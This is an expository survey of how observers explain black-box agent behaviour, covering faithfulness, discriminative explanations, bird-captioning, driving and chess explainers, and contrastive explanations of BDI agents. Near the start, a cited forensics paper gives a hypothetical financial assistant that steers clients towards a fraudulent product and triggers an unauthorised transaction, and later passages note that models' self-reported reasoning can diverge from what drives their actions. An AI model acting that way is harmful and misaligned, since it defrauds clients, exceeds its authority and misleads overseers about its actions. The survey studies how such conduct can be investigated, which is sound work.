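# Natural-Language Explanations of Black-Box Agent Behaviour and How to Test Whether They Inform

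## What an agent is and what an observer can see

In computing, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a program that plays Pac-Man, a robot that clears rubble, and a language model that books flights through an airline's software. Many agents now run on large neural networks, and even their developers cannot tell from the numbers inside why an agent chose an action. People can still explain such an agent by watching what it does in each situation and writing down why they think it did so. It is hard to know whether these explanations are any good.

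Users, operators, developers and investigators want such explanations for different purposes. A user wants to know whether to accept what the agent has just done or step in. An operator, the firm that deploys the agent, has broader questions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) lists several, including what the agent can do, which of several agents suits a task, and when to trust a recommendation. Developers want to find and fix faults. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) observes that most tools for reading agents' logs serve developers and do little for users, operators or regulators. Investigators need an account of what went wrong that will stand up in court. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a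 financial advisory firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can examine its own logs and the company that built the model can look inside it, but a regulator can see only the assistant's outward behaviour.

### Situations, actions and policies

In a simulated search-and-rescue task from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), two agents move around a grid of squares with rooms, rubble and trapped victims. The engineer can remove rubble, and the medic can rescue victims once the rubble is gone. The situation, or "state", is everything that bears on the engineer's next choice, including where it stands, which rooms it has explored and where there is rubble. An action is one thing the engineer can do next, such as moving a square east. The policy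 is the rule, usually hidden, by which the engineer picks an action in each situation. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions.

In symbols, *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the agent takes there, and the policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, π gives one action probability 1 and the others 0 in each situation. The observer sees a trajectory, which is the sequence *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, but does not see π.

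Zhang and colleagues wrote their policies by hand, so they knew the real reasons for the agents' actions. Under the Search policy, the engineer explores every room before removing any rubble. Under Rescue, it removes rubble as it finds it. Under Fixed, it walks a set route and ignores both rubble and victims. The agents see only part of the grid at a time, which is easy to forget when looking at the whole map. An explanation that cites rubble the engineer could not see is wrong, however well it fits the engineer's path.

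A language model that uses tools fits the same scheme. Its actions are the messages it sends and its tool calls, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Whatever a call returns becomes part of the next situation. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write the trajectory of such an agent as (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …), where *o* is the observation returned after each action. Here *s* is the agent's internal state, and an outsider can see only as much of it as the log records.

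Logs of this kind are messier than moves on a grid because they mix tool calls and outputs with timestamps, call identifiers and other by-products of the software. Vineis and colleagues therefore first sort the recorded material into user queries, tool inputs, tool outputs, errors, final responses and "reflections", which are passages where the model comments on its own progress. Reflections are self-reports, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such text can diverge from what drove the behaviour. An outside observer can therefore treat reflections as part of the agent's behaviour, but not as a reliable explanation of it.

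### What a black box grants and withholds

An agent is a black box to an observer who uses only its inputs and outputs, and not the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) or its internal activity as it runs. The owner may keep these secret, or nobody may be able to make sense of them. The observer always has a record of the situations the agent faced and the actions it took. Sometimes the observer can also rerun the agent, putting it into a new situation to see what it does.

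Auditors and forensic investigators define black-box access slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs, which means the auditor can rerun the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun require only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, which an investigator can get from old transcripts alone. They class logs of tool calls as grey-box access, one step below white-box access, which includes weights and training data. For explaining behaviour, though, these logs belong with what an outside observer can see, because they record what the agent did but not how the network computed it.

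Being able to rerun the agent matters because an explanation implies how the agent will behave in situations that nobody has recorded yet. For example, if "the engineer explores every room before it touches any rubble" is true, the engineer will walk past rubble right beside it as long as one room remains unexplored. An observer with only a record may find no such situation in it, whereas an observer who can rerun the agent can create the situation and see what the agent does. Tests in which people use an explanation to predict the agent's behaviour also require this ability, since nobody can mark the predictions without finding out what the agent does in the new case.

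Some methods that work "from observation" also rely on rerunning the agent. Zhang and colleagues use only situations and actions, but to fit a readable imitation of the agent, they also collect the agent's choices in situations the imitation reaches. A fixed archive of old trajectories would not supply those choices.

Software is usually easy to rerun. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) contrasts an AI system, which an auditor can query repeatedly, with a firm's human hiring practices, and adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for an agent that somebody else hosts, because providers update their models silently, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. The agent that answers today may not be the one that acted last month. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and the document stores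 they draw on change. A careful observer therefore runs each situation several times and records the version and date.

### One action or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes a policy's behaviour as a whole. *ReCCoVER* (2022) defines the two in roughly these words. "The engineer moved east to reach an unexplored room" is local, and "The engineer explores every room before it removes any rubble" is global. A reader can often work out the local explanation from the global one, but has to guess to go the other way. In *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, Gimenez-Abalos (2024) objects that explanations of single actions leave the reader to infer the course of action, and that the reader may infer it wrongly by treating the agent as if it were a person.

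Local explanations are still useful, partly because a user often has a question about only one action, and partly because a policy covers so many situations that a sentence summarising them all is hard to get right and easy to make vague. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes studies in which people were more receptive to global explanations in certain situations, but this does not establish a general rule.

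*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. It sorts methods along similar lines, with one class for the immediate context of single actions and another for long-term behaviour. A third class traces behaviour back to experiences in training, which an outside observer cannot access. Work on language-model agents has added the single run as a scope between the local and the global. Chaduvula and colleagues want to know, for example, why an agent abandoned a strategy halfway or failed to recover after an error. Even a complete account of one run can leave open what the agent would do on the next task.

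### Why a short trajectory fits many policies

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the engineer is at position (1, 0) on the grid and moves east. Both the Search policy and the Rescue policy produce this move, and they first differ at the next step. A person or language model that has seen only this move has no grounds for choosing between the two policies.

A single trajectory can be consistent with a very large number of policies. For example, an agent on a 10 by 10 grid might be able to move in four directions or stay put, and always take the same action on the same square. A trajectory through 12 squares fixes its policy on those 12. Any of the five actions remains possible on each of the other 88, so 5⁸⁸ policies, or about 3 × 10⁶¹, agree with everything the observer saw. If the agent acts partly at random, the trajectory does not fully determine its policy even on the 12 squares it visited.

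Most of those policies are implausible, such as one in which the agent walks in circles everywhere except along the recorded path. An observer can rule out nearly all of them by assuming that the agent is pursuing some goal, but some rivals usually remain. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this version of the problem by trying to infer, from what an agent did, the reward (the score attached to outcomes) that it was collecting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) repeats the long-standing view that this task is "fundamentally ill-posed", because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

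Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of an agent in a grid maze that takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. Square *x* may carry the only reward, or a second square, *y*, may carry a smaller one, with the agent passing through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* leads that way. Both explanations fit the agent's choice on every square, so the experimenter moves the walls and watches again. The agent's behaviour in one new maze shows that *y* does carry a reward. In another, the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, which gives an idea of how much each is worth.

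They also measured how much a single maze leaves undetermined. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one square carried a reward of 10, five squares carried 1 and the rest carried nothing. Even the best of the methods that saw only one maze had an error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately. Those methods knew what the agent would do from every square, which is far more than a trajectory shows.

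Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can rearrange the world at will between reruns, the number of reruns needed to recover an agent's rewards to a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. Reruns cannot show whether every reward has been doubled or had the same amount added to it, but neither change affects what the agent does. A more serious limit is that no experiment can rule out an agent that has no preferences at all and behaved as it did by accident. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, which one cannot take for granted with a trained network. Without that assumption, no finite number of reruns is enough, because some conceivable agent always matches on all the tests so far and differs on the next. In practice, observers only compare the rival explanations they take seriously, by looking for a situation in which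 those explanations predict different behaviour.

### Plausible, faithful, discriminative, informative

A language model, like a human writer, can explain an action confidently even when the evidence fits several policies. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, situations in which the agent's action fit both the Search and Rescue strategies, and asked it to explain the action. When the agent was following Rescue, the model named the strategy correctly in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on whether it had a sample of the agent's past behaviour. When the agent was following Search, the model got none of 20 right, with or without the sample. It had assumed Rescue throughout, presumably because people expect an engineer at a disaster site to clear rubble. A newer model might make better use of the sample, but any model given only the ambiguous step would have to guess.

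Those explanations were plausible, meaning convincing to a reader whether or not they are true of the agent. An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what determined the behaviour. For example, "It is going east to clear the rubble" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the agent is a Search engineer heading to an unexplored room.

A faithful sentence can also be useless for telling agents apart. "It went east because that was the shortest way to where it was going" may be true of the Search engineer, but it is just as true of a Rescue engineer that takes shortest paths. The sentence is not discriminative, meaning that it does not fit this agent while ruling out the others, so a reader cannot tell which agent it describes. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) builds the same idea into a probability model, with highlighted parts of the scene in place of sentences. An observer infers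 the agent's policy from the situation, the action and the highlighting, and the best highlighting conveys the right policy or avoids suggesting the others. People do not always hold explanations to that standard. In interviews after a study with 29 participants, Zhang and colleagues found that some knew an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much as the alternative or more, because it could hold for some other policy.

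An explanation is informative if it lets a reader say more that is correct about the agent than they could from watching it alone. "This is the engineer that started in the top left corner" is discriminative if the rival started elsewhere, but it is uninformative because anyone watching saw where the engineer started. *Self-CTRL* (2026) similarly judges a language model's explanations of itself by whether they help an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs (simulatability). Its example is a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, but a reader who knows it can tell where the model will refuse too much or too little.

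An explanation can be informative without being faithful to the program behind the behaviour. "The engineer is curious about rooms it has not seen" leads a reader to expect, correctly, that the engineer will pass the rubble by, but the program may be a short list of checks with nothing like curiosity in it. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method cannot guarantee faithfulness, and they compare its output to the ideas people form about their pets, which are rough but good enough to plan around. Gimenez-Abalos is more concerned, warning that a clear explanation may be a confabulation and that clarity and reliability tend to conflict, with the complete program code at one extreme and a readable but misleading summary at the other.

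*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot-control models that write out their reasoning before they act, separates mechanistic faithfulness from behavioural faithfulness. To verify mechanistic faithfulness, a researcher has to intervene on the steps between the situation and the action. Verifying behavioural faithfulness requires only recorded traces, so an observer who can only record and rerun the agent is limited to that kind. This is probably enough for a user who wants to know where the engineer will go next, but it is less adequate for an investigator who has to say under oath why the assistant sold the fraudulent product.

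## How an explanation differs from a caption

"It went east because that was the shortest way" is true of many agents, so a reader learns little from it about any one of them. Researchers had earlier met the same problem with programs that caption photographs. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a program that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence on why the name fits. They distinguish descriptions, definitions and explanations. A description is relevant to the image because it draws only on what the picture shows. A definition is relevant to the class, in this case the species, and is the same for every picture of that species. An explanation has to be relevant to both, so it cites visible features of the bird that distinguish its species from others.

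"Generating Visual Explanations" uses a photograph of a western grebe as its main example. An ordinary captioning program might describe it as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which is correct but would fit a Laysan albatross equally well. The paper's explanation is that the bird is a western grebe because it has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye", and the red eye rules out the albatross. A definition, by contrast, can describe features that are missing from the photograph. A model given only the species name wrote that a downy woodpecker had a red spot on its head, which was true of one photograph and false of another.

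### How the bird program learned to discriminate

The program is a neural network that writes a sentence one word at a time. Hendricks and colleagues trained it on two objectives at once, one for each kind of relevance.

The relevance loss ties the sentence to the photograph. For each training photograph *I* of species *C*, the network has to predict each next word of a sentence that a person wrote about it:

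L_R = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₀ … *w*ₜ, *I*, *C*)

Here *w*ₜ is the word at position *t*, *N* is the number of examples in a batch, and the sum runs over every word of every sentence. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, which it needs if training is to minimise it.) The loss falls as the network gives higher probability to the words people used. But people often write sentences such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fit several species, and a network that only imitates them will do the same.

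The discriminative objective deals with that. The network first samples a complete sentence, *w̃*. A separate classifier then reads the sentence, without the photograph, and estimates which species it is about. The reward is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct species:

R_D(*w̃*) = p(*C* | *w̃*)

Training minimises L_R − λ E[R_D(*w̃*)], where E is the average over sampled sentences and λ sets how much the reward counts. Words are discrete, so the reward can't be differentiated with respect to them. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes highly rewarded samples more probable. They scored whole sentences because single words rarely identify a species. For example, many birds are black and several have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird.

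The classifier receives only the sentence, so the network earns a high reward only by including enough detail to identify the species. The relevance loss is still necessary because, without it, the network could generate the same definition for every grebe.

The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, each with five sentences by human writers. Nobody had asked the writers to explain anything. When the classifier read human sentences it had not seen before, it named the right species 22 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for guessing. Hendricks and colleagues then compared the full model with four versions that lacked some part of it:

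| Model | Input | Discriminative reward | Overlap with human sentences (higher is better) | Rank of correct species, 1–200 (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank, 1–5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | species | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | photograph | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | both | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | photograph | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
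| Full explanation | both | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The overlap score is CIDEr, which counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. The species rank is the correct species' position when all 200 species are ordered by how closely the human sentences about them match the generated sentence.

The full model did best on every measure. The classifier also recognised the species from 59 per cent of the full model's sentences, against 22 per cent of the description model's. Hendricks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because they had trained the full model to raise that number. The classifier did far worse on human sentences, so the full model had probably learned phrases that suit this classifier in particular.

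The human result is much weaker. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs. The models' average ranks ran only from 2.78 to 3.22, and random ranking would give each model about 3. The definition model came second, although the paper's text puts the description model second. The model with the reward but no species name came last. The bird watchers slightly preferred sentences from a model with both the reward and the species name, but there is little sign that the reward alone makes explanations better for people.

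### From species to policies

The scheme of Hendricks and colleagues applies to agents if "policy" replaces "class" and the situation and action replace the photograph. In the search-and-rescue task of Zhang and colleagues, for example, an engineer at (1, 0) moves east. "It moves east" is a caption. "A Search engineer explores every room before it removes any rubble" is a definition, which holds whatever the engineer is doing. "It is heading for an unexplored room and ignoring visible rubble" is an explanation, because it accounts for this particular move and does not fit a Rescue engineer, which removes rubble as it finds it.

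Discriminative sentences are harder to write about agents than about photographs. The grebe's red eye is visible in the photograph, but the engineer's move east fits both policies. A sentence that discriminates between them has to draw on something outside the current state, such as the engineer's earlier moves, a rerun, or (in the method of Zhang and colleagues) a readable copy of the policy. The sentence can therefore be wrong even if the engineer does move east.

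Whether a sentence is discriminative also depends on the alternatives it has to rule out, and there is no ready list of policies comparable to the list of 200 species. The red eye distinguishes a grebe from an albatross but not from a bronzed cowbird, which also has red eyes. Likewise, "it is ignoring visible rubble" rules out the Rescue policy but not the Fixed policy, under which the engineer walks a set route past both rubble and victims. The reader needs the part about the unexplored room to rule out Fixed, and even that works only if the set route is unlikely to lead there.

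Giving the explainer the policy's name is risky. When Hendricks and colleagues gave their model a photograph of a cliff swallow wrongly labelled "painted bunting", it described colours that the bird did not have. An explainer given the label "Rescue" could similarly describe rubble that is not in the scene.

### How many bits a sentence carries

Information theory offers a way to measure the difference between a caption and an explanation. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

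Suppose a reader thinks the engineer is equally likely to be a Search agent or a Rescue agent. Suppose also that an explainer would give the sentence "It is heading for an unexplored room and ignoring visible rubble" with probability 0.9 for a Search agent and 0.2 for a Rescue agent, since explainers make mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a reader who hears the sentence should now believe:

P(Search | sentence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

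The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A 50/50 guess between two policies has 1 bit of entropy and an 82/18 guess has 0.68 bits, so hearing the sentence removes 0.32 bits of uncertainty.

If the explainer gives some other sentence, that is also evidence, and the probability of Search drops to 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11 and the entropy to 0.50 bits. The reader hears the original sentence 55 per cent of the time, so the average uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60 bits. The choice of sentence therefore gives the reader an average of about 0.40 bits about the policy, which is the mutual information between the policy and the sentence. "It moves east" provides no information about the policy, because an explainer would be just as likely to give it for either agent, and the reader's belief stays at 50/50.

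The number of bits an explanation gives a reader depends on what the reader already knows, so "It walked past the rubble" gives none to someone who watched the engineer do it.

A fall in uncertainty is not yet a gain in knowledge. If the engineer is really a Rescue agent and the explainer has made a mistake, the reader's entropy still falls from 1 bit to 0.68, but the reader is now 82 per cent sure of the wrong policy. So the score has to depend on the true agent. One such score is log₂ of the reader's probability for the true policy after the sentence, divided by the probability before it:

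| True agent | Sentence | How often | Probability of the true policy, before → after | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | heard | 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.82 | +0.71 |
| Search | not heard | 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.11 | −2.17 |
| Rescue | heard | 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.18 | −1.46 |
| Rescue | not heard | 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.89 | +0.83 |

Weighted by how often each case comes up, the scores again average 0.40 bits. But this holds only if the reader's figures for the explainer are correct. Suppose the explainer gives the sentence with probability 0.9 for both agents, while the reader still trusts the original figures. The average score is then about −0.40 bits, and the reader would have done better to ignore the explainer. GPT-4 did something similar in the ambiguous states of Zhang and colleagues when it had no readable copy of the policy. It tended to assume Rescue whichever policy the engineer was following.

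The reward in the bird study already has the right form, because p(*C* | *w̃*) is the probability of the correct species, not just the classifier's confidence in some species. An equivalent reward for agents is harder to compute because someone has to know the true policy, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### What the car does and why

The BDD-X dataset pairs captions of driving with reasons. To build it, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, asked annotators to watch dashcam videos as if they were driving instructors. The annotators typed what the driver was doing in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The dataset covers 6,984 videos, 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 actions.

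A check on annotator agreement gives some idea of how much the reasons add to the captions. In 165 clips, two annotators had written identical captions, such as "the car slows down". The overlap between their reasons was 200.7 on the CIDEr scale. When Kim and colleagues took the second reason from a different video with the same caption, the overlap fell to 136.7. So the reasons include some information about the particular scene that the captions leave out. But 136.7 is still high, presumably because people give the same few reasons for the same few manoeuvres.

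Reasons are also harder to get right than descriptions. Kim and colleagues trained networks to write both, and human judges rated the output on 250 video segments. A majority of judges accepted 91 to 94 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the network, but only 62 to 66 per cent of the reasons.

A sentence can contain the word "because" and still be only a caption. One BDD-X annotator wrote that the car heads down the street "because the street is clear", which fits almost any car on a clear street. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper about a driving model that writes out its reasons, finds similar faults throughout later driving datasets. Some annotations give only advice to be cautious and name no driving decision. Others cite sunny weather or wide roads, which have little to do with what the car did. Still others cite events that had not yet happened when the car acted, because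 the annotator had seen the whole clip.

NVIDIA's remedy was a stricter procedure for annotators. They first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list whatever could have influenced it. They then see what the car does next, pick the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lane), and write a reason that uses only the factors already listed, along with any routing or traffic rules that apply. They should prefer the immediate cause, so if the car is second in a queue at a red light, the reason is the stopped car in front. This procedure makes the reasons more specific, but they are still an onlooker's judgement of why the car acted.

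*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in a scene by how they affect a car's behaviour. Suppose a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian near the crossing and another car parked on the right shoulder. The light is active, because the car's motion would change if the light were absent. The pedestrian is dormant, because they do not affect the car now but could within half a second by stepping out. The parked car is a distractor, because it is in plain view but neither affects the moving car nor could within that half second. A caption can list all three, but an explanation of why the car is driving on should cite the light.

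Current driving models are not good at this sorting. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about such scenes. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than chance. The answer key is also limited because the scenes are recordings and nobody could rerun the drivers. A language model proposed which objects mattered, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of its scene graphs.

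### Naming a chess move and giving its purpose

In chess, anyone who can see the board can name the move, so a comment that only names it is a caption. Researchers have long treated such comments separately from other kinds. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) uses different components to describe a move, judge its quality and plan ahead. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) shows its program's comments beside those of an earlier system. The earlier system's comment on several moves is just "A good move", while the newer program's comment on one move is that White "defends e4 and clears the way for the c2-c4 push".

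"A good move" goes beyond what is visible but is useless for telling players apart, because it fits any sound move by anyone. The comment about e4 gives a purpose, and a reader can check it against the position and expect the pawn to advance. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to work through the alternatives, because recommending a good move does not establish why it is better than the others.

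In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well recent models produce descriptive, analytical and background commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. To score the analytical part, a language model breaks it into single claims and the logical links between them, then checks each against the state of the game. For the six models tested, an average of 25 per cent of the claims and links passed. GPT-5.4 did best at 44 per cent, while human commentators reached 78 per cent.

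Those scores partly reflect the test conditions, because Zheng and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or set it to its minimum. On a sample of the board-game positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 21 to 53 per cent when it could reason at length. The marking is also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 81 per cent of the links. Zheng and colleagues call this score "analytical faithfulness", but it measures whether a comment is true of the game. A comment can be true of the position and have nothing to do with why the player chose the move.

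A simple way to test how much of a chess explanation is really a caption is to delete the name of the move and see what information remains. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, did this with explanations that GPT-4.1-mini had written for its own moves in endgame puzzles. A second language model received the position and the explanation and had to guess the move. Nearly all of the apparent information was the name of the move. On a set of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B guessed right 68 per cent of the time with the full explanation, 7 per cent with the move removed, and 5 per cent from the position alone. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 74, 2 and 1 per cent.

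I would not conclude from this that the explanations were empty. The guessing models are weak at chess and often failed to return any usable move, so they may have missed hints that a strong player would catch. An explanation can also give a sensible purpose that fits several moves. But the result shows that a test of explanations should remove the caption first, because otherwise the explanation will get credit for information in the caption. The bird program avoided this problem because its network wrote only the words after "because", and the species name came from a fixed opening phrase.

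### Reasons the system never used

The main objection is that a sentence can identify a class by features the system never used. The bird classifier might have recognised the grebe from the water around it, but "It has a red eye" would still be true, rule out the albatross and receive the same reward.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how the system actually works, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visible evidence supports the answer, such as "because it has red eyes". They chose to produce justifications because people who know nothing about computer vision may find them more useful. That seems fair for someone learning to recognise birds, but a justification is much less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier.

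Kim and colleagues tried to make explanations of driving more introspective, which required access to the inside of the network. Their controller gives each region of the image a weight, and regions without weight cannot affect the steering or speed. They trained some versions of the explanation generator to attend to the same regions as the controller, and let another version attend to any region. In one scene, the controller was attending to the car ahead. The versions trained to match the controller produced explanations that said the car in front was moving slowly, while the unconstrained version missed it and produced one that said the car was turning right.

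The human judges accepted reasons from all three versions at similar rates, 64.0 per cent for the free version and 66.0 and 62.4 per cent for the two linked ones. This is expected if people who see only the scene can judge only whether a reason fits it. The link is also looser than true introspection because, as Kim and colleagues note, a region with weight may still have no effect on the driving.

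Many newer driving models write out their reasons before they plan a path, but those reasons need not reflect how the model plans. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning changed such models' planning scores only slightly, whereas removing the inputs about the car's own state and navigation caused large drops. The paper's hypothesis is that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Chembu and colleagues also found no correlation across models between how accurately they answered causal questions and how well they predicted the right path when the scene changed.

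An observer who has only the agent's behaviour can still claim quite a lot, I think, provided the claim is about what the behaviour depends on. Chembu and colleagues define an active object by what would happen without it, and their definition doesn't refer to the driver's internals. An observer who can rerun the agent can test for this kind of dependence by marking every room as explored, leaving the rubble where it is, and putting the engineer back at (1, 0). If the engineer now turns to the rubble, its move east did depend on there being an unexplored room. An observer with only old recordings can show only that the explanation fits the record and that the rival explanations they considered do not.

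Experiments like this can settle some questions that seem to be about the agent's internal workings. Suppose the engineer passes the rubble only because its rubble detector is broken. While rooms remain unexplored, it may behave just like a Search engineer, and "ignoring visible rubble" predicts its moves correctly. Once every room has been explored, a Search engineer starts clearing rubble, but one with a broken detector does not. If two programs choose the same actions in every situation, though, an observer cannot tell them apart by watching or rerunning them and has to give both the same explanation.

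## What an explanation can cite: goals, contrasts, causes and expected outcomes

An observer can explain the same action in several ways, depending on what the explanation cites. Suppose a Search engineer moves east towards the last unexplored room while rubble is in view. The sentences below are made-up explanations of that move, each in a different style.

| Style | What it cites | Why the engineer moved east |
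|---|---|---|
| Reason | goals, beliefs and preferences | It wants to see every room before it clears rubble, and it believes the room to the east is unexplored. |
| Causal history | a lasting trait, or where the goals came from | Its programmer gave exploring priority over clearing. |
| Enabling factor | what made the action possible | No wall blocked the way east. |
| Contrast | the difference between the action and an alternative | It moved east instead of turning to the rubble because one room was still unexplored. |
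| Causal chain | a later action that this one makes possible | It moved east so that it can look into the last room and then start clearing rubble for the medic. |
| Expected outcome | what the agent will probably gain or lose | Going east should complete the search within a few steps, though any trapped victims will wait longer. |
| Feature | the parts of the situation that affected the choice | The unexplored room mattered most, and the rubble made no difference. |

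All seven sentences could be true at once, but they differ in what the explainer has to know and what a reader can predict from them.

### Reasons

A user who asks why an agent did something usually expects the kind of answer a person would give. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed what philosophers and psychologists have learned about such answers, because most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller considers the psychologist Bertram Malle's work the most complete on explanations of behaviour.

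According to Malle, people explain unintentional behaviour, such as falling over, by its causes alone. For an intentional action, they can give the person's reasons, meaning the desires, beliefs and preferences the person acted on. They can also give the causal history of those reasons, such as culture, personality or an unconscious motive. Or they can take the intention for granted and explain how the action succeeded by citing an enabling factor, such as a skill.

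Miller thinks causal histories apply to machines too. If a planning program always picks the lowest-cost plan, that preference works like a personality trait, because it stays the same whatever the program's goal is. Such traits are useful to a reader because they hold beyond the current situation. "It puts exploring before clearing" also applies to the next building, while "it wants to see the room to the east" stops being true once the engineer has seen the room.

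*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) offers a logic for finding the earlier events that gave an agent its goals. In its running example, a rescue drone does not know about a thunderstorm at one of its stops, but a controller does and can send it messages and requests. An explanation of a detour could cite the controller's warning as well as the drone's belief that there was a storm. To derive such an explanation, though, someone has to write down what every agent knows and its goals in order of priority.

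A reason lets a reader predict what the agent will do when something gets in its way, because an agent with a goal will try other means if one fails. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this equifinality. Miller repeats an example in which a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet. Romeo would climb the wall or knock it down, but iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at it. So anyone who claims that the engineer wants to see the room to the east should expect it to go round a wall that blocks its path.

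When people explain an action, they give only some of their reasons. Miller cites evidence that they favour desires over beliefs, and leave out a belief if it is obvious to the listener. In Broekens and colleagues' experiments with software agents, the best explanation depended on the task. Stating the goal alone worked well when a single action could achieve it. When the action was part of a longer sequence, people also valued hearing what the agent would do next.

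Citing reasons can make an agent look more rational than it is. In Malle's account, giving a reason implies that the agent knew the relevant facts and acted on them. But an engineer that walks a set route may enter an unexplored room without registering that it is unexplored.

### Contrasts

Someone who asks why the engineer moved east usually expected it to do something else. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

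A contrastive answer can be short because it has to cover only the difference. If a program labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of the label "beetle" would have to cover the wings and eyes as well.

The foil can be another action by the same agent, but the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, also describe contrasts between two objects and between two times. For agents, these lead to questions such as "Why does this engineer pass the rubble when that one clears it?" and "Why is it clearing rubble now when it walked past it before?" A question that contrasts two agents is a direct request for a discriminative explanation. The answer to a question that contrasts two actions may not be discriminative, because many agents could have the same reason to prefer one action to the other.

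#### Fetching a staff card

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) computes both full and contrastive explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programs already contain goals and beliefs. Each program is a goal-plan tree. Some goals require the agent to complete all the branches below them, and others require it to choose one. A branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

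In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Shop coffee is good but costs money. This time, the agent has money, both cards are available and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

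To explain why it fetched its own card, the algorithm starts from that action and works up the tree. It collects the goals that the action served, leaving out goals that merely offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee". It adds the conditions that had to hold for the agent to get this far. Wherever the agent had a choice, the algorithm also looks at the branches it did not take. If a branch was unavailable, the explanation includes the condition that failed. If it was available, the explanation includes a preference for the branch that the agent took. The full explanation has six parts:

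| Part of the full explanation | Type | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | goal | no |
| A staff card was available | belief | no |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | no |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | preference | no |
| It had its own card | belief | yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | preference | yes |

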